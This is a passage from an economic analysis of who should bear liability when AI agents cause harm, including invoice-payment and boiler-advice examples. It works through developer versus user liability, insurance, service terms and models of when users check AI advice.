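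For agents, the harder conflict is between limiting the number of tasks, which calls for the user to bear the remaining loss, and encouraging the developer's unverifiable research, which calls for the developer to bear it. Guerra and colleagues assign the loss to the developer and expect prices to limit the number of tasks. The developer can record how much each customer uses the agent and charge a fee per task equal to the harm it expects to pay for, which in their model is (t/r)p(x, y)H. In the batch example, the fee would be $25. Together with $20 of monitoring, the owner would face the full cost of $45 and turn down the batch, which saves her only $30. The developer would still want to make the agent safer, because a safer agent would let it charge a lower fee than its competitors.

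They argue that the reverse would be harder, because a developer can count tasks more easily than a user can judge the quality of safety research. That is a good reason to put the remaining loss on the developer. But a count of tasks doesn't measure how dangerous each one is. A developer that charged the same for a reply about opening hours as for one about a gas smell would discourage too many harmless tasks and too few dangerous ones.

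A tax could have the same effect as the fee. Shavell notes that negligence combined with a tax on the injurer's activity could give both parties the right incentives. In *Loss-Sharing between Nonnegligent Parties*, Dari-Mattiacci, Lovat and Parisi (2014) explore sharing the loss when neither party was careless. Sharing it between user and developer would give the user some reason to delegate less. In the batch example, though, the developer would stop investing under an even split, because it would again have to spend $25 to save $22.50.

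Parisi (2023), in *Liability or No Liability?*, extends the residual rule to other third parties who control the setting of an accident. If two swimmers collide and neither was careless, the pool's operator would pay, even if nothing at the pool was defective. The operator would then have a reason to improve safety beyond what the law requires, and could recover the cost through the entrance fee. Parisi calls the rule second-best because it assumes the operator's safety investments matter more than how often people swim.

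An AI agent may have several such third parties. The bank that sent the heating firm's payment could perhaps have checked the supplier's name against the account. *Delegation Rights* would make the platforms that agents use responsible for negligence in basic authentication and security. But under Parisi's rule, only one party can bear all of the remaining loss, so someone would have to decide whether the bank or the developer would do more to prevent harm if it bore that loss.

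### What courts would need to know

Shavell points out that under any of these rules, courts must determine the right level of care for at least one party, and generally need to know how both parties' care affects the risk. Under the residual rule, courts don't have to set a standard for the developer's research, but they must still decide what adequate monitoring is and whether the owner did it.

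The right amount of monitoring depends on how safe the agent is. Suppose a new version makes an error in 1% of batches without monitoring and 0.5% with it. Monitoring then prevents only $5 of harm per batch on average, which no longer justifies its $20 cost. A court that still required monitoring would make careful owners waste $15 a batch. Courts have had generations to settle what counts as careful driving, but the right way to monitor an agent could change with each release.

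Liability can lead users to monitor their agents even if courts miss some careless users. If the developer has invested in safety, a user who skips the $20 cost of monitoring risks $55 in damages, so she monitors as long as courts would catch her more than 36% of the time (20 ÷ 55). The $55 includes damages for errors she would have missed even if she had monitored. Guerra and colleagues would hold the user liable only when her carelessness was the main cause. If that means she pays only for the $30 of expected harm that monitoring would have prevented, courts have to catch her at least 67% of the time (20 ÷ 30).

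Developers could help provide evidence of whether the user was careless. A developer that pays unless the user was careless has a strong reason to record what the user did, and Guerra and colleagues expect robot makers to install decision logs to do this. They think developers would gather such evidence better than victims could. They are probably right about agents, since the developer often runs the software that creates the log. But the developer has no similar reason to keep evidence that the user was careful. A log also can't show whether a four-second approval was careless or just a quick look at a simple invoice.

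Courts could also blame careful users too readily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that current law exposes the human who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the memory or retrieval system that caused the error. The agent's reliance on an old boiler message was an error of that kind. Ordinary people also differ in how they assign blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving AI systems. One gave an AI system 35% of the fault for deleting files, but added that the system could delete them only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Another gave the AI 40% in the same case. Software cannot pay damages, so a real court would have to assign that share to a person or a firm.

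These mistakes affect the developer as well as the user. In the batch example, the developer invests only if it expects to pay for at least 56% of the harm. Suppose a fifth of users are careless and courts identify all of them, courts wrongly blame a fifth of the careful users, and a fifth of victims never make a claim. The developer then pays for about 51% of the harm (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and investing $25 saves it only $23. No single one of these failures would stop it from investing, but together they do. Users who don't monitor the agent because they trust it too much also weaken the developer's reason to make it safer. If those users cannot pay what they owe, the victims bear the loss.

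The developer can also affect how much monitoring costs, for example with a clear screen that shows each payment next to its invoice. *A Neglected Interdependency in Liability Theory* finds that when an injurer's care changes what the victim's care costs, most of the standard rules still work, but strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence does not. Residual developer liability has much the same structure, with the user in the victim's place. A screen that cost the developer $5 per batch and saved the owner $10 would be worth building, but it would not reduce the damages owed by a developer whose users already monitor. A confusing screen could even reduce those damages if it led more owners to give up checking and courts then found those owners careless. The developer's main reason to build the better screen would be that customers might pay more for it.

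## Does it matter who is liable if prices and contracts can shift the cost?

So far the agent's price has been the same under every liability rule. In a real market, an owner who has to pay for the agent's mistakes will pay more for an agent that makes fewer of them, and a developer that has to pay for them will add the expected damages to its price. Either way, the owner and developer together bear the whole loss, so both can gain from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and they can agree by contract on who takes it. On this argument, the law decides only which of them pays the compensation. FindLaw's overview of products liability suggests that the subject could be a branch of contract law if unregulated markets worked efficiently. That suggestion concerns injured buyers, but the reasoning extends to injured strangers as long as the owner or developer has to compensate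 them.

Suppose, for example, that the owner is liable for the monthly batch of invoices, where an error costs the suppliers $1,000. If she monitors, she expects to pay $70 in damages with the ordinary agent and $25 with the safe one, so she would pay up to $45 more for it. The safe agent costs only $25 more to make, so the developer invests, and competition keeps the extra charge near $25. Her $20 of monitoring, the extra charge and the expected damages come to $70, the lowest possible total.

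If the developer is liable and can see whether she checks the payments, it invests in safety. It adds $80 to the price for an owner who doesn't check ($25 for safety work and $55 for expected damages) and $50 for one who does. The $30 discount is worth more to her than the $20 of time that checking takes, so she checks, and the total cost is again $70.

### Users who can pay and can see what they are buying

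Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, worked out when a market reaches this result. They had in mind products such as guns, cars and lawnmowers, which can injure people other than the buyer. In their model, competing manufacturers each offer a price and a level of safety. Consumers see both, then decide how much of the product to buy and how carefully to use it.

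Let r be the manufacturer's safety spending per unit, x the user's care per unit, and p(x, r) the probability that a unit causes harm H. If we ignore other production costs, competition drives the price down to r. A user who pays for all the harm then faces a cost per unit of

r + x + p(x, r)H

This is the full cost of the unit to everyone. She takes the right amount of care and chooses the manufacturer with the best r, because both reduce the sum. She also buys another unit only if it is worth more to her than the sum. User liability alone therefore leads to the right care, safety and quantity, without victims having to sue the manufacturer.

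When buyers can see how safe an agent is, they pay for research that makes it safer, even if courts cannot verify that research. This also removes the earlier conflict between limiting the number of tasks and encouraging such research.

Hay and Spier put the loss on users because they assume that consumers can see a product's features, while manufacturers cannot see or control how carefully consumers use it. Those assumptions are reasonable for a lawnmower but may be nearly reversed for an AI agent. The developer can log which payments the owner opened before approving them, but the owner cannot inspect how the agent was trained or tested. If the developer can reward the owner's monitoring and the owner cannot judge the developer's safety work, the same reasoning favours developer liability.

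### Safety that buyers cannot see

Suppose the owner can't tell the safe agent from the ordinary one, as in the previous section. She will not pay $45 more for a claim she can't check, so the developer gains nothing by investing and the total is again $90. It now matters who is liable, because a liable developer would invest even if no buyer could tell the difference. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), a survey of the theory, also treats such information gaps as a departure from the ideal market.

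The owner would learn little from experience about which agent is safer. With one batch a month and no monitoring, she could expect 1.2 errors a year from the ordinary agent and 0.66 from the safe one, and chance could easily hide that difference in a single year. A company that runs thousands of batches could measure it, so Hay and Spier's assumption fits large buyers better than small ones.

A developer can also make a promise that small buyers understand, such as paying for any error as long as the owner checked the payments. Keeping that promise would cost the developer $25 per batch in damages if it had invested in safety and $70 if it hadn't, so it would invest and could offer the covered agent for an extra $50. The owner would keep checking to stay covered, and the total would return to $70. She would need to know only that the developer would pay, and nothing about its safety work.

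### Users who cannot pay

Suppose the owner's firm is strictly liable but has only $300 to lose. Monitoring costs her $20 and cuts the chance of an error by three percentage points, which saves her only $9 in expected damages. The safe agent cuts it by 4.5 points, so she would pay at most $13.50 more for it, but it costs $25 more to make. She therefore takes neither precaution, even though she can see exactly how safe each agent is. She also wouldn't pay $50 for the developer's promise, since her expected damages without it are only $30. And she delegates any batch that saves her more than $30, although each batch causes $100 of expected harm.

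Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed injurers who are too poor to pay the damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. In Shavell's model, a strictly liable injurer takes no care if its assets are below some low level, and above that level care rises with assets.

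Negligence works better here, as it did when some victims never recovered their losses, because an owner who takes due care owes no damages. If courts treat monitoring as due care, the owner of our $300 firm will spend $20 on checking to avoid $30 in expected damages. She would check whenever she had more than $200 at stake, compared with about $667 under strict liability. But a user who owes nothing after checking has no reason to pay for a safer agent.

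Many users could be in this position, including individuals and small firms. A larger company could put itself there by running its agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

Hay and Spier's remedy is to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot. They call this residual-manufacturer liability, but it differs from the residual developer liability described earlier, because it depends on the user's wealth and not on whether anyone was careless. If the user can pay only w, the manufacturer's expected share of the damages goes into the price, which becomes r + p(x, r)(H − w). The user adds her care and her own expected damages, x + p(x, r)w. Together these again make

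r + x + p(x, r)H

The user therefore faces the full cost of each unit when she decides how much to buy, and manufacturers have a reason to choose the best level of safety given the care she takes. She still takes too little care, because once she has bought the product she weighs care only against w.

In the batch example, the developer would cover $700 of each error:

| Agent, used without monitoring | Added to the price | User's own expected damages | Total |
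|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Safe | 63.50 | 16.50 | 80 |

The safe agent is cheaper to buy even though it costs more to make. The developer invests in safety, the owner still doesn't monitor, and the total cost falls from $100 to $80. The owner also turns down batches that save her less than $80.

The remedy is less reliable when users can't see how safe an agent is and have moderate wealth. If the owner has $500, she and the developer each bear half of every loss, and neither acts, as under the even split in the previous section.

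### When customers differ

A developer that pays for its customers' accidents has to recover the cost from all of them, including the careful ones. Hay and Spier show how this can drive away harmless buyers, using the example of a product that costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. Everyone values the product at more than its full cost, including any harm they cause, so everyone should buy it. Without manufacturer liability, everyone does, at $10. If the manufacturer has to pay for the harm, the price must rise to $13. The harmless buyers then leave, and the price rises to $310. Only the harmful 1% still buy, and they value the product at just one cent more than they pay.

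The same mechanism applies when the numbers are less extreme. The price reflects the average harm customers cause, but it should reflect the harm caused by those who would leave if the price rose. Making the manufacturer pay the shortfall works better when the dangerous customers are the first to leave.

Differences in users' wealth cause another distortion. A solvent user who bought the same agent as an insolvent one would pay for accidents twice, once through the price and again in court. In Hay and Spier's model, manufacturers respond by selling solvent buyers a product safer than it should be, at a price too high to attract insolvent buyers. For agents, this might mean a business edition with more approval steps than its tasks justify. Hay and Spier find that leaving liability with users alone is better when enough of them are solvent.

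Both problems arise because the seller cannot tell its customers apart. An agent's developer may know a lot about its customers, such as whether a customer's agent can access a bank account and how often it pays a new recipient. The developer could charge riskier customers more, although it would still struggle to find out how much each could pay in damages.

### Subscriptions and prices per task

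A user who must pay for all the harm considers the harm from each extra task, however the developer sets its prices, while a user who isn't liable considers it only if the price reflects it. A flat subscription charges nothing more for an extra task, which is why the owner in the previous section delegated an extra batch that wasn't worth its full cost.

Flat prices also make light users pay for heavy ones. Suppose one firm delegates two batches a month and another delegates 18, with $25 of remaining harm in each batch. A liable developer expects to pay $50 for the first firm's errors and $450 for the second's, so a flat subscription has to charge each firm $250 to cover them. If the first firm cancels, the second firm's charge rises to $450. A fee of $25 per batch would keep both as customers if the agent was worth its full cost to each.

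Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, note that companies sell agent services through subscriptions, usage charges and per-task fees. A usage charge based on computing would reflect the expected harm only if riskier tasks also needed more computing. An agent that pays $5,000 to the wrong company may use much less computing than one that writes a harmless report.

### What developers' contracts put on users

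Developers mostly use contracts to shift the risk of an agent's actions to the user. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for what its agents do and share on their behalf, including purchases. The terms also require users to set appropriate limits and review the agent's actions. Anthropic's consumer terms likewise make users responsible for all actions taken through its services.

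Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave business customers to judge where outputs need human review. In most disputes, the terms bar both sides from recovering lost profits and cap recovery at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A firm that pays $200 a month could therefore recover at most $2,400, even if Anthropic had been negligent, unless the applicable law overrides the limit.

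Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI providers accept towards users, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. It found that all four shifted risk to the user and that paying for a subscription made no material difference. Google capped its liability at the greater of $200 or 12 months of fees, and xAI at the greater of $100 or the fees paid. In the market that Hay and Spier describe, some developer would offer better protection at a higher price if buyers valued it enough. These products could lack it because buyers don't value it enough, or because developers don't yet know what to charge.

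The neighbour never agreed to these terms, so they cannot stop her from suing the developer, but they can require the user to reimburse the developer. Anthropic's business customers must cover certain claims that outsiders bring against it, including claims related to the customer's inputs, and the 12-month cap does not apply. Lawyers could argue over whether that wording covers the boiler fire. If it does, and the law makes the developer liable to the neighbour, the user pays what she can and the developer bears the rest, which resembles Hay and Spier's remedy. If the law makes only the user liable, the neighbour bears whatever the user can't pay.

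Copyright is the main exception to this pattern. Since October 2023, Microsoft (2023) has offered to defend commercial customers against claims that output from its Copilot services infringes someone's intellectual property. It later extended the offer to its Azure OpenAI Service and promised to pay any resulting judgments. Customers who can configure the safety systems themselves qualify only if they apply Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. OpenAI makes a similar promise to business customers, but it does not cover test versions of its products or customers who disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

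Like the promise in the batch example, these promises require the developer to pay only if the user took specified precautions. Strict conditions weaken them, and Berry (2025), an analyst of Microsoft's licensing, expects few customers to qualify for Microsoft's protection. Because the promises cover only intellectual property, they would not pay for the neighbour's flat or the workshop's missing money.

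### Guarantees for a single task

Hua and colleagues propose a broader promise, the Agentic Risk Standard, which sets rules for holding and releasing money when an agent does a job. For a task such as writing a report, a third party holds the agent's fee until someone has verified the work. When the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter can also insure the task and require the agent's provider to put up collateral.

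In their example, a user named Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The provider charges him a $2 fee and locks up $1 of its own money, and the underwriter charges him 20 cents for insurance. If the agent makes an error that the policy covers, the underwriter repays Andy up to an agreed limit, and the provider may lose its dollar. Andy can refuse the insurance, but then he has to sign a statement accepting the full risk.

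This design deals with several of the problems above. Each premium covers one task, so it isn't hidden in a flat subscription fee. The collateral gives even a poor provider something to lose. If underwriters charge more for unreliable agents, the premium also gives buyers a sign of how safe an agent is. But the standard leaves it to others to estimate the risk, and Lichtenberg reports that the researchers expect this to be the main bottleneck. *RAILS* (2026) proposes a complementary clearing system that would issue the instructions to release, refund or pay out the money.

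The standard mainly protects the user's own money. Hua and colleagues argue that people who can't limit their losses will delegate only low-stakes tasks, so a guarantee should lead them to give agents more autonomy. A guarantee could be useful for currency exchange, but it wouldn't help outsiders unless the policy also covered their losses.

### When insurance helps and when it weakens incentives

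Ordinary business insurance may stop covering some of those losses. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. That exclusion would probably apply to the burnt flat. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* says insurers had asked for tools to deal with the risk.

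The exclusion is optional. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) notes that cyber, professional or property policies may still cover some AI losses. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that filings for AI exclusions were increasing, but that the exclusions' scope might stay unclear until policies came up for renewal. Some insurers instead add explicit cover for AI. Fenwick expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, with exclusions first and separate policies later.

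Suppose the heating firm has $40,000 in assets and the fire costs $150,000. With full insurance, the neighbour recovers everything and the owner loses little. With the exclusion, the owner could lose the whole firm, so she has more reason to monitor the agent. But the neighbour can then recover at most $40,000.

Insurance can also make people more careful, if they have little to lose and the insurer can observe their care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, cutting the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves him $100 on average. With $500,000 of cover from an insurer that can see his precautions, it saves him $500 in premiums. If the insurer can't see them, cover weakens his incentive, partly because paying the premium leaves him with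 less to lose.

Return to the owner with $300, and suppose the law requires her to insure the full $1,000 loss on each batch. The outcome depends on what the insurer can see:

| Insurer can see | What the owner does | Premium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and the agent's safety | Monitors and buys the safe agent | 25 | 70 |
| Only the agent's safety | Buys the safe agent | 55 | 80 |
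| Neither | Takes no precautions | 100 | 100 |

The middle row may be the most realistic. An insurer with thousands of customers can compare error rates that a single owner could never measure, and it can check permissions and payment limits more easily than it can check how much attention she pays. Even in the last row, the premium gives her a reason to delegate fewer batches, because each one now costs her $100 instead of an expected $30.

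She would be unlikely to buy this policy voluntarily because, as Shavell explains, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses she could never have paid herself. Making insurance mandatory solves that, but it can exclude users who can't afford the premium in advance, even if they would gain more than the expected harm they cause. The alternative is to require a minimum level of assets, which Shavell finds can work better when insurers can't observe how careful users are. It excludes the poorest users without making the others less careful.

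If the harm is large enough, developers may also be unable to pay for it. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that developers of the most advanced models bear strict but capped liability for catastrophes, and that the law require them to insure against it, as it does for nuclear power. Nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to inspect plants, and Trout expects AI insurers to monitor developers and advise them on safety, but not to remove every incentive to take too little care. The developer's liability would also be exclusive, so a user whose agent was involved in a catastrophe would owe the victims nothing. Any financial reason for her to limit the agent's autonomy would then come from her own possible losses or the developer's terms for using it.

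## When does liability make users check the AI's work?

In the invoice example, monitoring a batch always made an error less likely. But many checks only give the owner information, and she still has to decide what to do with it. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model that decision in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. They ask who should pay when someone relies on a hallucination, which is a confident, plausible output that is false, and harms an outsider.

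They have in mind experts who take advice from AI, such as a doctor deciding whether to operate or a lawyer deciding whether to settle. A user is in much the same position when an agent proposes an action and waits for approval.

### A risky action, a safe action and some advice

The user chooses between a safe action, which gains nothing and harms nobody, and a risky one, which gains V. With probability q the circumstances are bad, and the risky action then causes harm H to an outsider and a loss d to the user. The loss d combines damage to the user's reputation with the user's concern for the victim. Liability rules can shift H to someone else, but not d.

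At the heating firm, the safe action might be sending a technician to a faulty boiler, and the risky one emailing the customer instructions for fixing it. If each unit in the paper's numerical example is $10, emailing instead of visiting saves the owner $40 (V = 4). In three cases out of ten (q = 0.3), the instructions are dangerous, causing $200 of damage next door (H = 20) and costing her $40 in reputation (d = 4). Without advice, a liable owner would always send the technician, because emailing would leave her $32 worse off on average (40 − 0.3 × 240 = −32).

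The AI then recommends one of the two actions. With probability p it is reliable and its advice is right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is right half the time by chance. So p is lower than the share of correct answers. For example, an AI with p = 0.5 gives the right advice 75% of the time.

Before acting on the advice, the user can spend k on a check, which catches a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm. In the example, k is 0.2, or $2 of the owner's time, and m is 0.8. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate a check with an engineer who notices that the AI's bridge is too low for the ships that must pass under it. If the check catches a hallucination, the user learns that the advice is worthless, but not that the opposite advice would be right. If the check finds nothing, some doubt remains, since it misses one hallucination in five.

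### What a liable owner does

Suppose p is 0.5 and 1,000 customers write in. Emailed instructions would be harmless for 700 of them and dangerous for 300. The AI recommends an email in 600 cases, of which 75 are dangerous. 250 of the 600 recommendations are hallucinations, but most of those happen to be harmless.

If the owner follows all 600 recommendations unchecked, she saves $24,000 on visits and loses $18,000 in damages and reputation, which leaves $6,000. If she checks them all, she spends $1,200, catches 200 hallucinations and sends a technician in those cases. The other 400 recommendations save her $16,000, but 15 of them are dangerous and cost her $3,600. Checking leaves her with $11,200 instead of $6,000, so she chooses to check.

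When p is 0.9, the AI recommends an email in 680 cases, and 50 of these recommendations are hallucinations. Checking would cost $1,360 and catch 40 of the hallucinations. Each catch saves $32, the expected loss from sending an email on worthless advice. Checking would therefore save $1,280, less than it costs, so she follows the AI without checking. When p is 0.1, she would lose money on the AI's recommendations even if she checked every one, so she ignores the AI and always sends a technician.

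The two switching points follow from the same comparison. Let L be q(H + d) − V, the expected loss from taking the risk without useful advice, which is 3.2 in the paper's units. A liable user starts checking at

p = [(1 − m)L + k] / [(1 − m)L + k + 2(1 − q)(V − k)] = 0.84 / 6.16 ≈ 0.14

and stops at

p = [mL − k] / [mL − k + 2(1 − q)k] = 2.36 / 2.64 ≈ 0.89

She rejects advice to take the risk when p is below 0.14, checks it when p is between 0.14 and 0.89, and follows it unchecked when p is above 0.89. If she couldn't check, she would reject it until p reached 0.36, so being able to check lets her use the AI at lower values of p. Given the AI's accuracy, these choices are all best for society, because she receives the gain and bears the harm, the loss of reputation and the cost of checking.

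The upper switching point depends heavily on the stakes. If the damage were $2,000 instead of $200, a liable owner would keep checking until p passed 0.99. An AI can therefore be reliable enough to follow unchecked on one task but not on another, even if it makes mistakes equally often on both.

### What changes when the developer pays

Under developer liability in this model, the developer pays for harm when the user followed the AI's recommendation to take the risk. A user who takes the risk against the AI's advice still pays.

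With the paper's numbers, the owner then never checks the AI's advice. Sending an email on worthless advice saves her $40 and costs her an expected $12 in reputation, so she would send it even if she knew the AI had hallucinated. Without the AI she would have sent a technician, but with it she follows favourable advice at every level of accuracy, so she is partly buying cover against liability.

Splitting the damages does less to encourage checking than one might hope. With the same numbers, she never checks if she bears less than 51% of the damages. At 60%, she checks only when p is between about 0.06 and 0.61, and when p is higher she follows the AI without checking.

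The case for making developers liable is that it leads them to improve the AI. De Chiara and colleagues assume that buyers know the general state of the technology, p₀, but cannot see how much the developer spends to improve on it. As in the previous section, a developer that isn't liable then makes no improvements, because it can't charge for them.

A liable developer saves $30 in expected damages for each hallucination it prevents, because 15% of hallucinations lead an unchecked owner to cause $200 of harm. Preventing one is worth $44 in total, counting the owner's savings and reputation. The developer therefore invests in prevention, but less than it should.

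The table applies the paper's investment costs at several starting levels of accuracy. Values are in dollars per customer, net of harm, checking and investment.

| Accuracy before investment (p₀) | User liable | Value | Developer liable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | User checks | 1.96 | Developer doesn't sell the AI | 0 |
| 0.5 | User checks | 11.20 | Accuracy rises to 0.63, no checking | 9.87 |
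| 0.7 | User checks | 17.36 | Accuracy rises to 0.80, no checking | 17.81 |
| 0.9 | No checking | 23.60 | Accuracy rises to 0.98, no checking | 26.01 |

Developer liability starts to do better than user liability at a starting accuracy of about 0.65. More generally, De Chiara and colleagues prove that user liability can do better only where it leads the user to check. Once the AI is good enough that even a liable user wouldn't check, user liability no longer helps, while developer liability still improves the AI. They conclude that the best rule may change as the technology advances. For agents, this could mean different rules for different tasks at the same time, since one agent might be very reliable at moving appointments and poor at judging boiler faults.

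If buyers could see accuracy, user liability would lead to the best choices by both parties, much as in Hay and Spier's market.

In the model, the answer is simpler for low-risk actions, meaning those worth taking even without advice. If only one case in ten were dangerous, sending an email without advice would be worth $16 on average. The owner would follow favourable advice unchecked whoever was liable. If the AI advised against an email, she might check that advice before overriding it, but she would pay for any harm herself under either rule. Developer liability therefore does not change what she does with the advice. It only makes the AI more accurate, so for low-risk actions it is always the better of the two rules.

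### Users with a reputation to lose

A doctor or an architect may stand to lose much more than $40 in reputation. Suppose a dangerous email costs the owner $200 in reputation and the other numbers stay the same. She now has a reason to check the AI's work even if the developer pays the damages, because sending an email based on worthless advice costs her an expected $60 in reputation and saves only $40.

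If the owner is liable, she checks the AI's advice when p is between 0.25 and 0.96; if the developer is liable, she checks when p is between 0.10 and 0.83. Developer liability thus leads to too little checking of fairly accurate AI, as one would expect, but also to too much checking of poor AI. When p is 0.2, a liable owner would ignore the advice and send a technician, while an owner who risks only her reputation checks the advice and emails the customer if she finds nothing wrong. The extra checking is harmful here because sending a technician would have been better.

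De Chiara and colleagues also report that developer liability makes a user with a reputation at stake refuse an AI that a liable user would adopt. They reason that the user expects not to check the AI's work, worries about a bad outcome and so stays with the safe action.

This result doesn't seem to hold in the paper's own model. At the same accuracy and price, a user who isn't liable could check the advice and go ahead if she finds nothing, just as the liable user does. She would be better off than the liable user, because the developer would pay for any harm. The paper's conditions for the result also can't all be met unless a check catches more than 100% of hallucinations.

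Developer liability can still lead to too little use because the developer may decline to sell. In the table's first row, the owner would pay up to $19.70 for each use, but the developer would expect to pay $20.88 ($17.75 in damages and $3.13 for improvements), so it doesn't sell. Under user liability, the owner would buy the AI and check it, for a small net gain. Concern for reputation can also stop a developer from investing. If the owner won't follow the AI below some level of accuracy, and the developer's own savings don't justify reaching that level, the developer won't invest and the owner won't buy.

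Better checking can also weaken the developer's incentive to improve accuracy. Suppose the developer is liable, the owner has $200 of reputation at stake and p₀ is 0.6. If the owner's checks catch half of all hallucinations, the developer raises accuracy to 0.66. If they catch 80%, the developer raises it only to 0.62, because she now prevents most of the harm it would have paid for. Some of that reduction is sensible, since improving an AI matters less when someone checks it well. But the developer ignores the owner's checking costs and the useful jobs she gives up when she discards advice that was right by luck, so it may rely on her checks even when a more accurate AI would have been cheaper overall.

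A better starting technology can do harm by leading the owner to stop checking. With the same $200 of reputation at stake, she stops when p passes 0.83. If further improvement is too expensive for the developer, the value per customer then drops from about $20.70 to $16.70, because the AI has barely changed but the owner no longer catches its mistakes. If she were liable, she would have kept checking.

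### Passing liability to the developer after a check

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a conditional rule, under which the user is liable unless she checked the AI's work, in which case the developer is. This resembles Guerra and colleagues' residual rule, but in Guerra and colleagues' model monitoring itself lowered the risk, whereas in this one the user can check, find a hallucination and email the customer anyway.

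If a court can find out what the user's check revealed, she must act on it to escape liability, and the rule works well. With the paper's original numbers, she checks and sends a technician whenever she finds a hallucination. The developer remains responsible for the hallucinations she misses, so it also has some reason to invest.

If the court can tell only that she checked, her cheaper option is to spend $2 on a check and email the customer whatever the result, since the developer will pay for the damage. This is worth doing whenever there is more than a 1% chance that the favourable advice is dangerous, because 1% of $200 is $2. She therefore checks at every accuracy up to about 0.95, but the checks never change what she does.

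These are the results for a starting accuracy of 0.5:

| Rule | What the owner does | Final accuracy | Value per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User liable | Checks and acts on the result | 0.50 | 11.20 |
| Developer liable | Follows favourable advice unchecked | 0.63 | 9.87 |
| Conditional, court can see the result | Checks and acts on the result | 0.53 | 11.94 |
| Conditional, court sees only that she checked | Checks and ignores the result | 0.63 | 8.61 |

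The conditional rule is the best or worst of the four, depending on what can be proved in court. An agent's log could show that the owner opened the boiler manual before approving an email, but it might not show that she realised the manual contradicted the email. A strong concern for reputation would reduce the problem, because an owner who expected to lose $200 worth of reputation wouldn't send the email after finding a hallucination. De Chiara and colleagues find that if courts can verify that a user checked, user liability can beat both alternatives only when courts can't verify what the check found and the user has little reputation to lose.

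Under the conditional rule, an owner who checks honestly can still check too much. When the court can see the result, she keeps checking until p reaches 0.93, even though checking stops being worthwhile at 0.89. Above 0.93, she skips the check and accepts liability, so the developer no longer has a reason to invest, and plain developer liability is better.

For low-risk actions, the rule can also lead the owner to pay for a less accurate check and skip a more accurate one. Suppose one case in ten is dangerous, p is 0.5 and a court can see what a check found. Favourable advice then carries about $7.14 of expected damages. The owner will send the email either way, so she benefits from a check only when it misses a hallucination and protects her from damages. A check that catches 80% of hallucinations saves her $1.43 in damages, which is less than its $2 cost. One that catches only half saves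 her $3.57, which makes it worth buying.

Microsoft's conditional promise to cover copyright claims works similarly. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that the promise encourages customers to use Microsoft's AI and commits the company to invest in avoiding infringement. Such terms may work better for copyright filters, whose settings a developer can inspect, than for checks that depend on what a person noticed.

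### Users who trust the AI too much

So far, the owner has not been able to see how accurate the AI is, but she has guessed correctly. Suppose instead that p is 0.5 and she believes it is 0.9. Even though she is liable, she thinks checking isn't worth $2, so she follows the advice unchecked, and the value per customer falls from $11.20 to $6. Her over-trust now makes developer liability the better rule. It still gives $9.87, because she never checked under that rule anyway and the developer's investment doesn't depend on her beliefs.

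The conditional rule holds up better in this example if courts can see what she found. She keeps checking as long as she believes p is below 0.93, because a check also frees her from liability. If she believed p was 0.95, she would stop checking, and the value would again be $6.

Economists studied a simpler form of this problem before AI advice existed. As *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* recounts, Spence showed in 1977 that a competitive market without liability provides the wrong amount of safety if buyers misjudge how safe products are. Strict liability for the producer corrects this. Hay and Spier, citing Spence, acknowledge that misjudged risks could also undermine their own result, which favours user liability.

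Suppose a liable owner expects an agent to cost her $5 per task in damages when the true figure is $25. A safer version would cut the damages to $10 and cost $10 more to make. She expects it to save her only $3 in damages, so she buys the ordinary one. If the developer is liable, it has to charge $25 per task to cover the ordinary agent's damages, and $20 to cover the safer agent's damages and extra production cost. She then picks the safer agent because it is cheaper. The higher price also stops her from delegating tasks that save her only $6.

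*Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1982) studies markets where sellers can raise prices above cost and buyers underestimate their losses from defective products. Strict liability leads to the right level of safety, but the seller's markup makes people buy too little. Negligence can also lead the seller to make the product safe enough, but buyers bear the remaining losses. Because they underestimate those losses, they buy more than they would under strict liability, which partly offsets the effect of the markup.

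Suppose the remaining harm is $20 per unit, buyers think it is $5, and the seller adds a $15 markup. Leaving aside other production costs, buyers face a cost of $35 under strict liability. Under negligence they believe they face $20, which happens to equal the real cost. Polinsky and Rogerson find that if the seller has enough market power, no liability at all can be better than negligence. The product is then less safe, but the extra sales matter more.

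*The Role of Bias in Economic Models of Law* (Miceli and Segerson, 2021) reviews the later work. When buyers misjudge risk, full producer liability is better in a competitive market, but shared liability can be better if the producer is a monopolist and buyers underestimate the risk.

These models explain why over-trust can justify making the developer pay, but the effort a user puts into each decision has to be analyzed separately. A developer that pays for all the harm may choose the right price and level of safety and still leave the user with no incentive to think decisions through.

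### How a developer share can help

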